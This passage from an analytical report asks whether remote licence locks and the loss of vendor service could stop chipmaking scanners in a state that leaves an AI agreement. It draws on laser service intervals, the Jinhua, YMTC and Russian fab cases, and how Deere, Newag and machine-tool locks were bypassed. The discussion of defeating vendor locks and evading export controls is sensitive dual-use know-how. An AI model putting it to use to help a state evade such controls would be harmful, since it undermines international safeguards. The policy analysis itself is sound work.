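A state that stole the key used to sign licences could write its own and keep its scanners running for ever. Theft of the key used to sign firmware would be more dangerous, because the thief could remove the lock from one country's scanners or, with a way to deliver an update, shut down another country's. Petrie also points out that someone could persuade an employee of the manufacturer to add a back door.

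An attacker might destroy keys instead of stealing them. If every copy of the licensing key were lost, no one could issue new licences, so all the locked machines would eventually stop. Petrie's off-switch paper recommends encrypted backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must sign together. Separate keys would also make sense for scanners, because a stolen key would then unlock only some of them.

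Joint signing would also help with the political problem. Aarne and Petrie consider having rival blocs build security hardware for each other's AI chips, but doubt that this would work for the processor that checks licences, because the bloc that built it could leave flaws in it and use them to restrict the other's chips. They suggest instead that each bloc supply its own processor, with the device locking down if the two disagree. If scanners worked this way, no bloc could secretly unlock its own machines, but a disagreement or an ordinary fault could stop a fab.

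ASML puts the cost of an idle machine at thousands of euros a minute, and even a thousand a minute comes to 1.44 million a day. The company's director of customer support told Microsoft that a one-day outage could cost a chipmaker millions. An ordinary breakdown usually affects one scanner, but a mistake at the licensing office could stop every scanner in a fab, or in a whole country, at once. Under the Price Quotation's terms, neither party is liable to the other for lost production, so a fab that signed similar terms would bear the cost of the vendor's mistake. A fab would surely want different terms before it accepted a lock.

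Longer licences make accidental shutdowns less likely. Petrie suggests that a chip's licence should last long enough, perhaps several days, for people to restore a broken connection or carry licences in by hand. With a three-month licence, a fab could keep running through almost any administrative failure, but a withdrawing state could also keep printing chips for up to three months before the lock took effect. In the off-switch design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, which protects against some kinds of tampering. Under the same rule, a fab would need new licences for all its scanners after every blackout. Storing the allowance through a blackout would avoid this, but the fab's engineers could then try to tamper with the stored allowance.

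### What the licence terms allow

A legal licence is a contract, so it can't by itself stop a machine from running. But it shows what customers have agreed to, and some of ASML's terms are broad. In the Price Quotation, the operating licence permits use of the software "and therefore the use of the entire system". Customers may not reverse-engineer the software, except where the law overrides that ban. They also agree to let ASML collect data from the machine remotely for as long as they own or operate it.

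Yet the same terms give ASML little right to switch a machine off. The customer has paid for the licence in full, and ASML may revoke it only if the customer defaults. A government's leaving an AI agreement wouldn't put a fab in default, so ASML would need a new clause or a legal order to justify a shutdown. The terms date from 2018 and accompany an old type of stepper, and a Chinese fab may have negotiated different ones for its immersion scanners. But they read like a general form, with separate provisions for buyers in China.

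Licences also complicate resale. ASML's covers one site and the customer cannot transfer it, so the buyer of a used machine would need ASML's agreement to run the software legally. KLA, an American maker of inspection equipment for fabs, addresses resale more explicitly in its *Pre-installed Software License Terms* (2019). Anyone who sells a KLA machine must first delete the software, unless KLA confirms that the buyer has taken out and paid for a licence. Customers who break the terms and ignore a warning lose the right to use the software, and KLA may inspect their premises twice a year.

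Second-hand listings suggest that scanners are not always resold with their software. Moov, an online marketplace for used chipmaking equipment, has listed an ASML scanner without its hard disk, but its listing for an immersion scanner from about 2008 gives the version of the software on it. A resold scanner with old software may have had no contact with ASML for years. Such machines would be the hardest to add a remote lock to, and a withdrawing state's courts would be unlikely to enforce the licence terms against its own fabs.

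### Adding a lock to scanners already in use

China already has the scanners that matter most for a breakout, so a lock built only into new machines would miss them. For AI chips, Petrie thinks a firmware update could, within about a year, add offline licensing to units already sold, provided they have signed firmware, protection against reinstalling old firmware versions, and secure memory. A basic version might take three months to develop and a more robust one six. More robust hardware would have to wait for new chips, which are two to four years away.

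It isn't publicly known whether ASML's installed scanners have those three features. If they do, the company could add an expiring licence by software alone. If they don't, a fab could remove the lock by reinstalling the old software, so ASML would have to fit new controller boards to make it last. The natural time to do this would be during a service visit. Under the Price Quotation, ASML keeps any part it removes during an upgrade, so the fab couldn't save the old boards to put back later. But it might already have spares, or be able to buy them from a dealer.

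A remote lock built on a scanner's existing maintenance functions would probably offer weak protection, because those functions are meant to give engineers access. Ansari warns against a similar shortcut in AI chips. The H100 has counters that could measure how much computing it does, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and owners can reach them through the firmware, so they offer the weakest protection against a determined opponent.

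The owner would have to cooperate in any case. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of future purchases, and an AI agreement could likewise make it a condition of continued service. The parties would then want proof that the lock was in place. A chip can prove this by signing a report that gives its firmware version and the oldest version it will accept. Inspectors could collect similar reports from scanners while the state was still a member, if the machines had the hardware to produce them. But the state's engineers would have access to the lock from the day it was fitted, and they could practise defeating it on spare boards for as long as they liked before their government gave notice of withdrawal.

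## What fails when parts, calibration and engineers are withdrawn

A fab would still depend on ASML even if its engineers had bypassed a remote lock or its scanners never had one. Scanners wear and drift, and keeping them accurate takes new parts, frequent calibration and engineers who know the machine. If ASML and its suppliers withdrew these, some faults would stop a scanner outright, while others would leave it running but spoil more of the chips.

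### The laser

Wear is best documented for the laser. DUV scanners use excimer lasers, which make ultraviolet pulses by sending electrical discharges through a mixture of neon and a little argon and fluorine. The discharges erode the electrodes inside the laser's chambers, and the light gradually damages the mirrors and windows. An immersion scanner's laser can fire 6,000 pulses a second, so manufacturers measure the life of these parts in billions of pulses.

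The two leading suppliers are Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. According to Cymer (2017), its immersion lasers had until then needed a service every 30 billion pulses, which in a busy fab meant every seven or eight months. New chambers and optics raised the interval to 40 billion. Cymer (2020) then announced a laser that could run for about a year between scheduled services. Gigaphoton's *ArF Light Source targets immersion lithography tools* (2006) gives intervals part by part for an early immersion laser, in which one chamber produces a weak but very pure pulse and a second amplifies it. Cymer's 2017 figures imply about 4 billion pulses a month, which allows a rough conversion into time:

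| Part | Billions of pulses | Months in a busy fab |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier mirrors (Gigaphoton, 2006) | 12 | 3 |
| First chamber (Gigaphoton, 2006) | 20 | 5 |
| Amplifier chamber (Gigaphoton, 2006) | 30 | 7 to 8 |
| Chambers and optics (Cymer, before 2017) | 30 | 7 to 8 |
| Chambers and optics (Cymer, 2017 upgrade) | 40 | about 10 |
| Newest laser (Cymer, 2020) | not given | about 12 |

Gigaphoton's later chambers last 60 to 80 billion pulses, or 15 to 20 months at the same pace.

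A scanner cannot print once its laser chamber fails. Yield would probably fall earlier, because a worn chamber produces less steady pulses and worn optics widen the light's range of wavelengths, which blurs the image. But the published service intervals include some margin. Cymer reported that most of the lasers it had upgraded were running past their target intervals.

A country's lasers wouldn't all fail at once. If each needed a service once a year and the dates were evenly spread, about a twelfth would come due every month. A fab could keep lasers running longer by printing fewer wafers, since the parts wear with each pulse rather than with time, or by moving good parts from one scanner to another. A stock of spare chambers would help more. Cymer offered its 2017 upgrade only to customers on its service programme, so a vendor can withhold its longest-lasting parts from a customer it distrusts,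 but it can't take back those already fitted.

The laser also uses up its gas. On one older Cymer model, the gas needed changing every billion pulses, or roughly once a week at the pace above. ASML's withdrawal would affect the gas supply least, because industrial gas companies can provide it.

### Water, wafer tables and drift

The water in an immersion scanner must stay very pure, but chemicals from the light-sensitive film on the wafer leach into it, and stray droplets leave marks when they dry. The immersion hood, which holds the water in place, and the bottom of the lens both need periodic cleaning. A serious leak would stop the scanner, but ordinary neglect would first cause defects on the wafer.

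AI chips suffer more from such defects than phone chips do, because they are larger. A simple model gives the share of good chips as

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Early ASML immersion scanners achieved about 0.01 immersion defects per square centimetre. If all of them were fatal, a single layer would cost 8 per cent of the output of an 8 cm² AI chip and 1 per cent of the output of a 1 cm² phone chip. Suppose neglect raised the defect rate tenfold. The fab would then lose 55 per cent of the AI chips but less than 10 per cent of the phone chips, and an advanced chip has many immersion layers.

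The wafer lies on a wafer table, whose surface must be extremely flat to keep the wafer in focus. Tables get dirty and wear down. Nikon's *NSR Maintenance Streamlined With New WT Cleaning System* says that cleaning a contaminated table by hand could take up to two hours, which is only a minor delay. A table that has worn too far needs replacing. *Improving Wafer Table Swap Classification in Lithography Systems*, a master's thesis on data from ASML, says that owners of the company's older dry scanners (the XT type, without water) sometimes buy replacements from third parties or depart from ASML's standard procedure, and ASML then loses track of the swaps. So an independent market for at least one part that wears out already exists, though the thesis describes it only for dry machines.

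The sensors that align the wafer also age. Mikroniek (2023), a Dutch engineering magazine, printed ASML design guidelines that suggest duplicating parts with short lives, so that the machine could, for example, switch to a spare alignment mark when the one on a sensor degrades. Such spares would let an unserviced scanner run somewhat longer, but the guidelines don't establish whether installed machines have them. A failed motor or position sensor would stop the wafer stage and therefore the scanner.

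Other errors come and go within hours. The lens and the mask absorb a little of the laser light, warm up and expand, which distorts the image by a few nanometres over a batch of wafers. The scanner predicts the distortion with a software model and corrects for it as it prints. There is also slower drift. In a patent application for ASML, Padiy, Menchtchikov and Middlebrooks (2011), in *Lithographic Apparatus and Device Manufacturing Method*, describe a module that returns the scanner to a fixed baseline "each day (or so)":

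1. The scanner exposes a monitor wafer through a special mask full of measuring marks.
2. A separate measuring tool reads the marks, and the module compares the readings with the baseline to find how far the scanner has drifted.
3. The module calculates corrections for overlay and focus, and the scanner applies them to every exposure on the production wafers that follow.

Small drifts matter because overlay is now so tight. Raaijmakers reports in *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer* that ASML's best immersion scanners had an overlay error of 3 nanometres in 2010, and that later models reduced it to 1.4 and then 1. If the error on a 1-nanometre scanner grew by two nanometres, the machine would still match the best of 2010, but the added error could be enough to spoil multi-patterned layers.

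A fab can do most of the daily correction itself, as long as the software and measuring tools keep working. Fabs already refine the method. *Scanner baseliner monitoring and control in high volume manufacturing* (Samudrala, Chung and colleagues, 2016) reports a 60 per cent cut in measuring time without loss of performance, and shows how to detect drift in scanners whose own monitoring still looked normal. But corrections have a limited range and can't repair a worn part. After a major replacement, the machine needs a much fuller recalibration, and a fab is more likely to need ASML's procedures and software for that. The vendors of the measuring tools, often American, could also withdraw at the same time.

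### The people who do the work

ASML employs around 10,000 people in customer support and meets more than 99 per cent of requests for parts within 24 hours, mainly by storing parts close to its customers. It also trains customers' own engineers to troubleshoot and maintain the machines. These arrangements speed up service while relations are good, but they would also help a state that left the agreement. Its government could seize any spare parts that ASML kept in the country, and the local engineers would keep what they had learned.

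Many of the engineers would stay too. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which analyses the American bill to restrict servicing, describes full-time vendor staff in Chinese fabs who do preventive maintenance, calibrate tools and swap parts. Most of them are Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, hire in China rather than sending people from home, and toolmakers commonly use local subcontractors. If the vendors left, ChinaTalk's analyst expects the fabs to rehire the same engineers at higher pay.

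These engineers would lose the support of the organisation behind them. ASML sends specialists from the Netherlands for some jobs, and a local engineer with a puzzling fault can normally ask someone who designed the part. TRUMPF, the German company that makes the high-power laser in ASML's EUV light source, trains ASML's staff to do over 95 per cent of the laser's service jobs on their own, according to TRUMPF service managers interviewed in Schilling's *The reliability of our products is crucial*. TRUMPF's experts do the rest and offer telephone support within 30 minutes when ASML needs deeper help. If DUV machines are similar, local engineers could handle the routine work for a long time, but each scanner would eventually develop one of the rare faults. It might then stand idle for weeks while they worked out something that specialists at ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven could have explained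 in an afternoon.

The withdrawal would be complete only if several companies took part. San Diego-based Cymer operates independently within the ASML group and services its own lasers. Gigaphoton is a separate Japanese company. Converge Digest's *Gigaphoton ships new light source* reports that ASML has certified one of its lasers for the NXT:2050i, an advanced immersion scanner. A fab with Gigaphoton lasers in its ASML scanners could therefore still get laser parts after losing ASML's help, unless Japan joined the withdrawal. ChinaTalk's analyst finds the American bill too vague to tell whether either laser company would have to stop deliveries, and notes that a Chinese laser maker might replace them.

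Other modules also come from specialists. For the NXT:2050i, Raaijmakers lists Zeiss for the projection lens, Berliner Glas for the wafer table and AAE for the immersion hood. An agreement would have to stop these firms from selling replacements, either directly or through a dealer. The lens must be among the hardest parts to get elsewhere, but it probably needs replacing very rarely, which helps a fab without a vendor.

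### Estimates of how long scanners would last

Unnamed experts cited by ChinaTalk think all the foreign tools in China's advanced fabs could be inoperable within a year of losing service. ChinaTalk's own analyst disagrees and expects no sudden halt, because the engineers would still be there. The analyst worries more about parts, and nobody really knows how a shortage would play out. Scanners worry the analyst more than other tools do, since China has good etching and deposition machines of its own. If ASML's machines did stop, advanced chipmaking in China could end "for some years".

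A year is about right for how long a scanner would last if its laser got no new parts, judging by Cymer's service intervals. That seems too short for a fab that has stocked up on chambers and optics and employs people who can fit them, and too long for a machine that loses a stage motor in the second month. Before becoming inoperable, many scanners would still print car chips acceptably, but most of the AI chips they printed would be unusable. A fab could sensibly move these scanners to easier layers and keep its best machines for the hard ones.

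In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would probably let some of ASML's licences for servicing and supplying parts in China lapse at the end of the year. TrendForce's *ASML Might Not Be Able to Provide Advanced Chipmaking Maintenance Services* (2024), which summarises the story, says that some equipment might have stopped working properly as early as 2025, within months of the lapse. But according to ChinaTalk's 2026 analysis, ASML still services Chinese fabs, including those that make advanced chips, so the prediction remains untested.

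ASML says that almost every lithography system it ever sold is still in use. It will support the PAS 5500, a family of scanners and steppers launched in 1991, until at least 2035. It also buys back old PAS 5500s, takes them apart, repairs the modules and resells them. These claims come from a page marketing refurbished machines, though ASML evidently finds buyers for them. A scanner's frame and lens can apparently last for decades if somebody keeps replacing the parts that wear out. The PAS 5500's long life is therefore little evidence of how any scanner would fare without that support.

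The German manufacturer Heidelberg Instruments was asked about one of its older laser lithography systems, a DWL 66 FS in Russia. After three years without qualified service or special parts, the company thought it highly unlikely that the system still met its original specifications, or even worked in any useful way. Heidelberg was inferring the machine's condition rather than reporting an inspection, and it had an obvious reason to play down what its product could do for Russia. The DWL 66 FS is also a different kind of tool, which draws patterns directly with a laser beam. Still, three years is a more cautious figure than one year, even though Heidelberg had an incentive to give a short one.

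### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

Vendors have withdrawn from chip plants before. The most complete case is Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company that had built a $6 billion memory-chip plant in the Chinese city of Jinjiang. It got its technology through a partnership with UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. By October 2018 Jinhua's pilot line was producing 5,000 usable wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018), and the company was within months of starting full-scale production of about 60,000. Then the US Commerce Department barred exports to Jinhua, and the Justice Department accused it of stealing American trade secrets.

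Staff from the American toolmaker Applied Materials left on the day of the ban. KLA and Lam Research, also American, recalled their engineers. Although ASML is Dutch, it pulled out within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. Many of Jinhua's employees found out only after the foreign staff had gone. Equipment deliveries stopped almost completely.

Jinhua tried to keep going by looking for tools in Japan and Korea, and the Chinese toolmaker NAURA kept shipping. But in early 2019, a Financial Times story carried by BusinessDay reported that production would have to stop by March because the plant was running out of imported materials. More than 200 of the 300 or so engineers from UMC had returned to Taiwan, some immediately and most on UMC's advice. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* adds that UMC had dissolved the team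 developing the memory chips and that Jinhua had given up on making them.

Jinhua's pilot line went from operating to shut down in about five months. Worn scanners are very unlikely to have been the reason, because the machines were new and a line making 5,000 wafers a month would not have used its lasers heavily. Jinhua ran out of materials and of people who understood the process, much like the failure Mark Liu had in mind when he said that a captured TSMC fab would stop working. The case is good evidence that a broad withdrawal by many suppliers can stop a line, but it provides little evidence about the effect of losing ASML's service alone.

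### YMTC, 2022

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) was already an established manufacturer when the United States introduced much wider controls in October 2022. Blocks and Files reported that it made about 5 per cent of the world's NAND, the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives, and thought the rules could cripple its fabs. YMTC had been mass-producing chips with 128 layers of memory cells since 2021, according to IDTechEx's *The Impact of Newly Added US Sanctions on the Chinese Semiconductor Sector*, and had announced a 232-layer version.

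KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of support staff from YMTC and paused upgrades to its tools, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. S&P Global reported that KLA had stopped servicing production lines for advanced chips anywhere in China. Expecting trouble, YMTC had tried in the preceding weeks to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*, although nobody confirmed how much it got. It was also unclear whether YMTC's own engineers could install and repair foreign tools, but its output seemed safe for the time being.

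The expected collapse did not happen. Two years later, SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* concluded that the Chinese chip companies under American controls "are thriving". It attributed this partly to widespread evasion and to workarounds that foreign suppliers found easy to use. *Tech War or Phony War?* (Fuller, 2023) argues that although China had made little progress in replacing foreign tools, its setbacks were smaller than first expected because the United States had been surprisingly generous with export licences.

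YMTC shows that a running fab can survive a partial withdrawal for years if it has stocked up and can still get some parts and help from abroad. IDTechEx and Tom's Hardware both wrote in 2022 that ASML could no longer help YMTC, but according to ChinaTalk, the Netherlands and Japan kept allowing their companies to service tools in Chinese fabs, even tools they could no longer sell there. Any lasting loss of service therefore fell mainly on American etching, deposition and measuring equipment, so YMTC's survival is not proof that a fab can do without its scanner vendor. The members of an AI agreement would have to close the gaps that let YMTC keep running, which the American government had not managed to do despite all its leverage.

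### Russian fabs after 2022

Russia provides the best evidence on how old ASML machines run without ASML's support. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that five ASML lithography machines, 15 to 20 years old, were in use there in 2022 at sites that included Mikron, a chipmaker near Moscow. ASML told The Insider that it did not service the machines and that parts for them circulated on a second-hand market it did not control.

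That market has kept them supplied. Using Russian customs data, the Dutch newspaper Trouw found that small Russian importers obtained ASML parts at least 170 times between February 2022 and December 2023. The Moscow Times' *Russian Firms Bought Dutch Microchip Making Machine Parts via China* (2024) reports that the parts came through Chinese intermediaries. They suited machines that ASML built from the late 1990s to the early 2000s. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia is importing ASML equipment in parts to produce microchips* (2024), owners of obsolete PAS 5500 machines around the world take them apart and sell the pieces online, often from countries without sanctions on Russia, and Russian buyers put them back together "like Lego". Some of the purchases may therefore have been used to reassemble whole machines rather than to repair those in use.

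Mikron has kept producing. It makes 180-nanometre chips in volume and 90-nanometre chips in small numbers, and The Insider puts its output at up to 4 billion chips a year, many of them simple ones for bank cards and passports. According to Technopolis Moscow, it opened two new lines in 2024, but these package finished chips and need no lithography. Another old chipmaker, Angstrem, is doing much worse. Its profit from sales fell by 98 per cent in 2025, and The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026) reports a net loss on revenue of 4.1 billion roubles. The article does not mention broken tools. Most of the loss came from about 290 million roubles that Angstrem owed to Russia's Deposit Insurance Agency in connection with a failed bank, and the company also has a far larger debt from a 2008 loan for a failed factory project.

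None of these sources gives wafer output year by year, so a gradual decline could have gone unnoticed. Russia's chip industry was also small to begin with. Strategy Partners' *Перспективы развития рынка микроэлектроники в РФ на горизонте до 2030 г* (2025), a market study by a Russian consultancy, puts the country's entire capacity at 106,000 wafers a year, in 200-millimetre equivalents. Jinhua's pilot line alone came to about 135,000 by the same measure.

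Crocus NanoElectronics, the plant that did close, was more advanced. It had set up a 65-nanometre process for a special kind of memory, but it could carry out only half of the production steps itself and depended on foreign supplies for the rest. The Insider reports that sanctions put it out of business. Carnegie Endowment (2023) counts foreign-made equipment among the industry's main weaknesses and points to trouble at Angstrem after American restrictions in 2016. The machines were therefore a problem well before the war, though not one serious enough to stop the simplest production.

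China could not copy the Russian solution directly. Chips with 180-nanometre features tolerate overlay errors that would ruin a multi-patterned layer, so a PAS 5500 rebuilt from second-hand parts can be good enough for Mikron. An immersion scanner rebuilt the same way might be useless for AI chips. Parts would also be harder to find, because many fabs have retired their 25-year-old machines and will sell the parts, but most immersion scanners are still too valuable to scrap. China would need parts for hundreds of scanners, and it would have no intermediary to buy them through, as Russia has in China. However, it has a large stock of machines to strip for parts and far more engineers than Russia.

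### A half-built fab and a running one

The same kind of cut-off finished Jinhua but not YMTC, largely because Jinhua still needed more from outsiders. Much of what vendors' engineers do in a new plant is install tools and get them to print to specification. Jinhua's second line was still waiting for this work, and the yield of its first line was still rising with UMC's help, so it couldn't reach full production with what it already had. YMTC had working tools, staff who ran them every day and a process that already produced chips for paying customers, so it could keep making the same chips when Lam and KLA stopped their upgrades.

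Advance warning and stockpiles also mattered. The ban caught Jinhua by surprise while it was running through its materials, whereas YMTC had at least a few weeks to buy parts. Jinhua also faced a ban aimed at it alone and criminal charges that frightened its Taiwanese engineers, so it is hard to say how long an equally unfinished plant would have lasted under YMTC's milder treatment. The contrast was similar in Russia, where Mikron had long since mastered its old processes but Crocus still needed others to do half the work.

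A state that withdrew from an AI agreement would choose when to leave, so its fabs would have more time to stockpile parts than YMTC had. If the fabs already made AI chips with multi-patterning, they would have a working process and scanners in good condition when service ended. Their output would probably shrink over many months as lasers came due for maintenance and overlay got worse. If they had only made simpler chips, they would have to develop the harder process without outside help, on machines that were slowly losing the accuracy it requires. If the state tried to add new lines, it would be in the same position as Jinhua in 2018, with an empty building and nobody to install the scanners.

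## How vendor locks on other machines were bypassed

A lock on a scanner would delay a withdrawing state only briefly if the state's engineers could remove it in a few weeks. No public record exists of anyone trying to bypass one, but makers of other expensive machines also use locks to keep control of them after the sale, and owners have spent years getting around those locks. The tractor and train cases are well documented. The evidence on stolen harvesters and exported machine tools is thinner, but those cases more closely resemble a contest with a hostile state.

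### John Deere tractors

Deere & Company's John Deere tractors and combine harvesters rely on electronic control units, small computers that run the engine, the transmission and other systems. Some repairs require a program called Service ADVISOR to calibrate or reprogram these units. For years Deere gave the full program only to its authorised dealers, while farmers and independent workshops could get a reduced version. According to *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*, an account of the later court case by the law firm Paul, Weiss, regulators alleged that this version could not reprogram control units and gave no access to Deere's troubleshooting database.

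A tractor might therefore not work even after a sound repair. In *Why American Farmers Are Hacking Their Tractors With Ukrainian Firmware*, a 2017 article from the technology site Motherboard, the Nebraska campaigner Kevin Kenney said that a tractor could not drive out of the workshop after an independent mechanic fitted a new transmission. A Deere technician first had to plug in a computer and authorise the part, which cost $230 plus $130 an hour. This kind of lock is called parts pairing.

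Farmers mostly bypassed Deere's lock with Deere's own software. Motherboard's reporter paid $25 to join an invitation-only forum and found dozens of threads from farmers trying to fix or modify their machines. Members traded Service ADVISOR (Deere's diagnostic program), files for programming particular control units, the drivers that let a laptop talk to a tractor, and programs that generate licence keys. Hackers in Poland, Ukraine and other eastern European countries had cracked much of the software. The article doesn't record how long the cracking took, but once it was done, a mechanic in Nebraska could buy the result without knowing any cryptography. This gave farmers roughly the tools a dealer already had, and they still depended on Deere for the control software itself.

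In 2022, a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, that he had gained full control of the operating system on two models of Deere display, the touchscreen computer in the cab. He ran the video game *Doom* on one of them. Precision Farming Dealer's *What Dealers Should Know About the Latest Deere Display Hack* reports that he had to alter the displays' circuit boards to get past the check for an authorised dealer, and that it took him months of trial and error. He thought someone could use the flaws he had found to build a tool that would make later attempts much easier. Deere replied that the attack had required persistent physical access, taking the hardware apart and reverse-engineering its software. That is reassuring about remote hackers, but a machine's owner already has physical access.

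Some press accounts overstated Sick Codes's demonstration by saying he could now take control of tractors. iFixit's *Playing Doom on a John Deere (And Why It Matters)* points out that he worked on standalone consoles in a lab, which is a long way from putting a new operating system on a combine and driving it into a field. It compares his work with that of two researchers who remotely took over a Jeep Cherokee in 2015, after more than a year of work on a real car. iFixit campaigns for the right to repair and admired the demonstration, which makes its caution more credible.

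American regulators later challenged the same restrictions in court, and in July 2026 Deere settled an antitrust case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and five states. For ten years, according to the FTC, Deere must offer owners and independent workshops the same repair resources as its dealers, including the ability to reprogram control units, pair new parts and restart a machine after an emissions shutdown. Deere admitted no wrongdoing. It had called the case baseless, according to *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026). In a separate class action, Deere agreed to pay farmers $99 million and to make its digital repair tools widely available. Final approval was expected some time after the new year, according to *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (Western Ag Network, 2026).

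The FTC's settlement with Deere, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), contains an exception for some models whose engines are made by an unnamed company. Deere needs that company's approval before it can open up several functions of the engines' control units. An ASML scanner's laser may likewise come from another company, Gigaphoton. Locking the whole scanner might therefore require more than one company's cooperation, and a fab that had defeated ASML's lock might still face another in the laser.

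The cases also show why a lock should be separate from the tools that mechanics use. Deere put its restrictions into service software that every dealer needed, so anyone with a copy could get past them. If ASML's service software could clear a shutdown, so could every engineer with a copy, and many of those engineers live in the countries where the scanners are installed.

### The harvesters from Melitopol

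Russian troops occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in March 2022 and took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership there. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister from that spring, describes how some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found them remotely locked. At the time of the report, the machines were at a farm near Grozny, and the thieves had apparently found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the locks.

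This account comes from one unnamed contact in an occupied city. Other outlets repeated it, and the German broadcaster DW acknowledged relying on CNN's source. The contact did not tell CNN whether Deere or the dealer had sent the command, and CNN published its report before it was known whether the consultants had succeeded. CNN also did not give the date when the thieves first tried to start the harvesters, so the report doesn't show how long the lock held.

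People tracked the stolen harvesters by their GPS equipment as far as a village in Chechnya. The thieves had evidently left the connection working for at least part of the journey. They may not have known that it mattered, but a government planning to leave an AI agreement would. The thieves also lacked the dealer's staff, manuals and software, all of which a fab would have in some form. CNN's contact remarked that the thieves could still make some money by selling the harvesters for parts. A withdrawing state could similarly use a few scanners that it failed to unlock as spare parts for the others.

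### The Newag trains

Newag, a Polish manufacturer, builds electric trains called Impuls. The Lower Silesian Railway, which runs regional services in south-western Poland, hired SPS, an independent repair company, to overhaul several of them. After the overhaul, the trains did not start. RailTarget, a railway news site, reports that while two trains were stuck in the workshop, SPS brought in a working train to tow one of them out of the way, and the working train also stopped as soon as it was coupled up. Another Impuls stopped in much the same way at a workshop in Szczecin. More than half of the trains were soon out of service, and the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements.

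Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but SPS found no mention of one in 20,000 pages of documentation. SPS was paying a penalty of several thousand zlotys a day. According to Railway Technology, an SPS engineer searched Google for people who could break into the trains' computers and found Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security specialists.

Dragon Sector copied the software from the trains' controllers and worked out what it did. The group presented its findings at a hacking congress in Hamburg in December 2023. By its account, some trains carried the GPS coordinates of rival workshops and would not move after standing in one of them for long enough. Others locked after a part was replaced. An undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab unlocked the trains. The group had trains running again within a few months of being hired, without help from Newag. Newag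 denies installing any such locks.

*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported in July 2024 that Newag had sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and gross copyright infringement. The proceedings opened on 28 August. Newag is asking for almost six million zlotys (about €1.4 million), according to Woźniak's *Newag admits*. But the company has conceded that the hackers did not modify the trains' software, which undercuts any suggestion that they made the trains unsafe.

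If Dragon Sector left the software alone, it must have unlocked the trains with something already in them, which fits its account of the buttons. A manufacturer needs a way to undo a lock, because locks go off by mistake and a permanently disabled train is useless. Here, anyone who read the code closely enough could find that way and use it. If the software is unchanged, whatever stopped the trains is presumably still in them and could stop them again, although the railway would now know what to do.

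A scanner lock would also need a quick way to release it, because stopping a scanner by accident is so expensive that ASML would insist on one. ASML could require a fresh signed licence to restart the machine, which an attacker can't work out by reading the software. But engineers under pressure to get a fab running again tend to want something simpler, such as a service mode that ignores the lock, and an attacker would look for that first.

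### Machine tools in Russia

Makers of the most precise machine tools sometimes fit a sensor that stops the machine if someone moves it. The sensors are meant to enforce export controls, since the same tool can cut parts for pumps or missiles. DMG Mori, a German-Japanese company, is one of the largest makers. A blog post, *High precision machines cannot move without the permission of the manufacturer* (2017), retells a story from a machinists' forum about a company that bought eight Mori milling machines and moved them to another of its plants. None of them would run afterwards, because the sensor, either a GPS receiver or a gyroscope, had detected the move and the machines needed an unlock code from the manufacturer. The story is a secondhand account of one forum member's experience, but DMG Mori itself says it is fitting more devices to prevent use after an unauthorised move, and also checks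 customers when it supplies parts or service.

Many Western machine tools still work in Russian arms factories. *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025), by the Ukrainian research group StateWatch, reports that Ukraine's military intelligence had identified 1,400 of them at 160 weapons plants. About 80 per cent had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of 2022. A relocation sensor doesn't stop a machine that reached its owner legally and was never moved, and the scanners in a withdrawing state's fabs would be in the same position.

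The remaining 300 or so probably arrived after the invasion. VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, describes Turkish middlemen who arrange transport, export papers and payment in roubles for machine tools bound for Russian military suppliers. It isn't clear how many of these tools had relocation sensors. Those that did may have needed an unlock code, but a middleman who plausibly claimed the machine was for a factory in Turkey might have got the code from the manufacturer, or installed the machine there first. Nobody has published a case of a Russian engineer breaking the lock, so the machines' presence in Russia is weak evidence that it can be broken.

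Whether a lock can be bypassed may depend more on people than on sensors. DMG Mori had a factory in Ulyanovsk, Russia. The company says it stopped production there and kept only three employees, to preserve the plant. Leave Russia, which tracks foreign companies' exits from the country, lists reports that the Russian government took over the plant in February 2024 and that former DMG Mori employees were supplying machine tools to defence companies by that summer.

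### Why the locks gave way

Everyone who got past one of these locks had physical access to the machine. Sick Codes could open the displays and alter their boards, and Dragon Sector could copy the trains' software and study it for as long as SPS kept paying. Neither had to break in over a network. A vendor lock has to protect a computer from its owner, which is much harder than the usual security task of keeping strangers out of a computer that its owner wants to protect.

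Sick Codes and Dragon Sector could also try again after a failure. Sick Codes spent months on attempts that didn't work, which was possible because tractor displays are small, plentiful parts. Dragon Sector could compare the trains in SPS's yard, which all behaved in the same odd way. The Deere display ran a version of Linux, which many people know well. Sick Codes might have needed longer if it had run an operating system unique to Deere.

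Bypasses spread furthest when service software leaked. Very few people can do what Sick Codes did, but anyone who can follow instructions on a forum can install a copied program. The crackers may not have needed insiders. One told Motherboard that he mostly distributed manufacturers' software that anyone could download but that needed a licence to run, so he may only have had to defeat the licence check.

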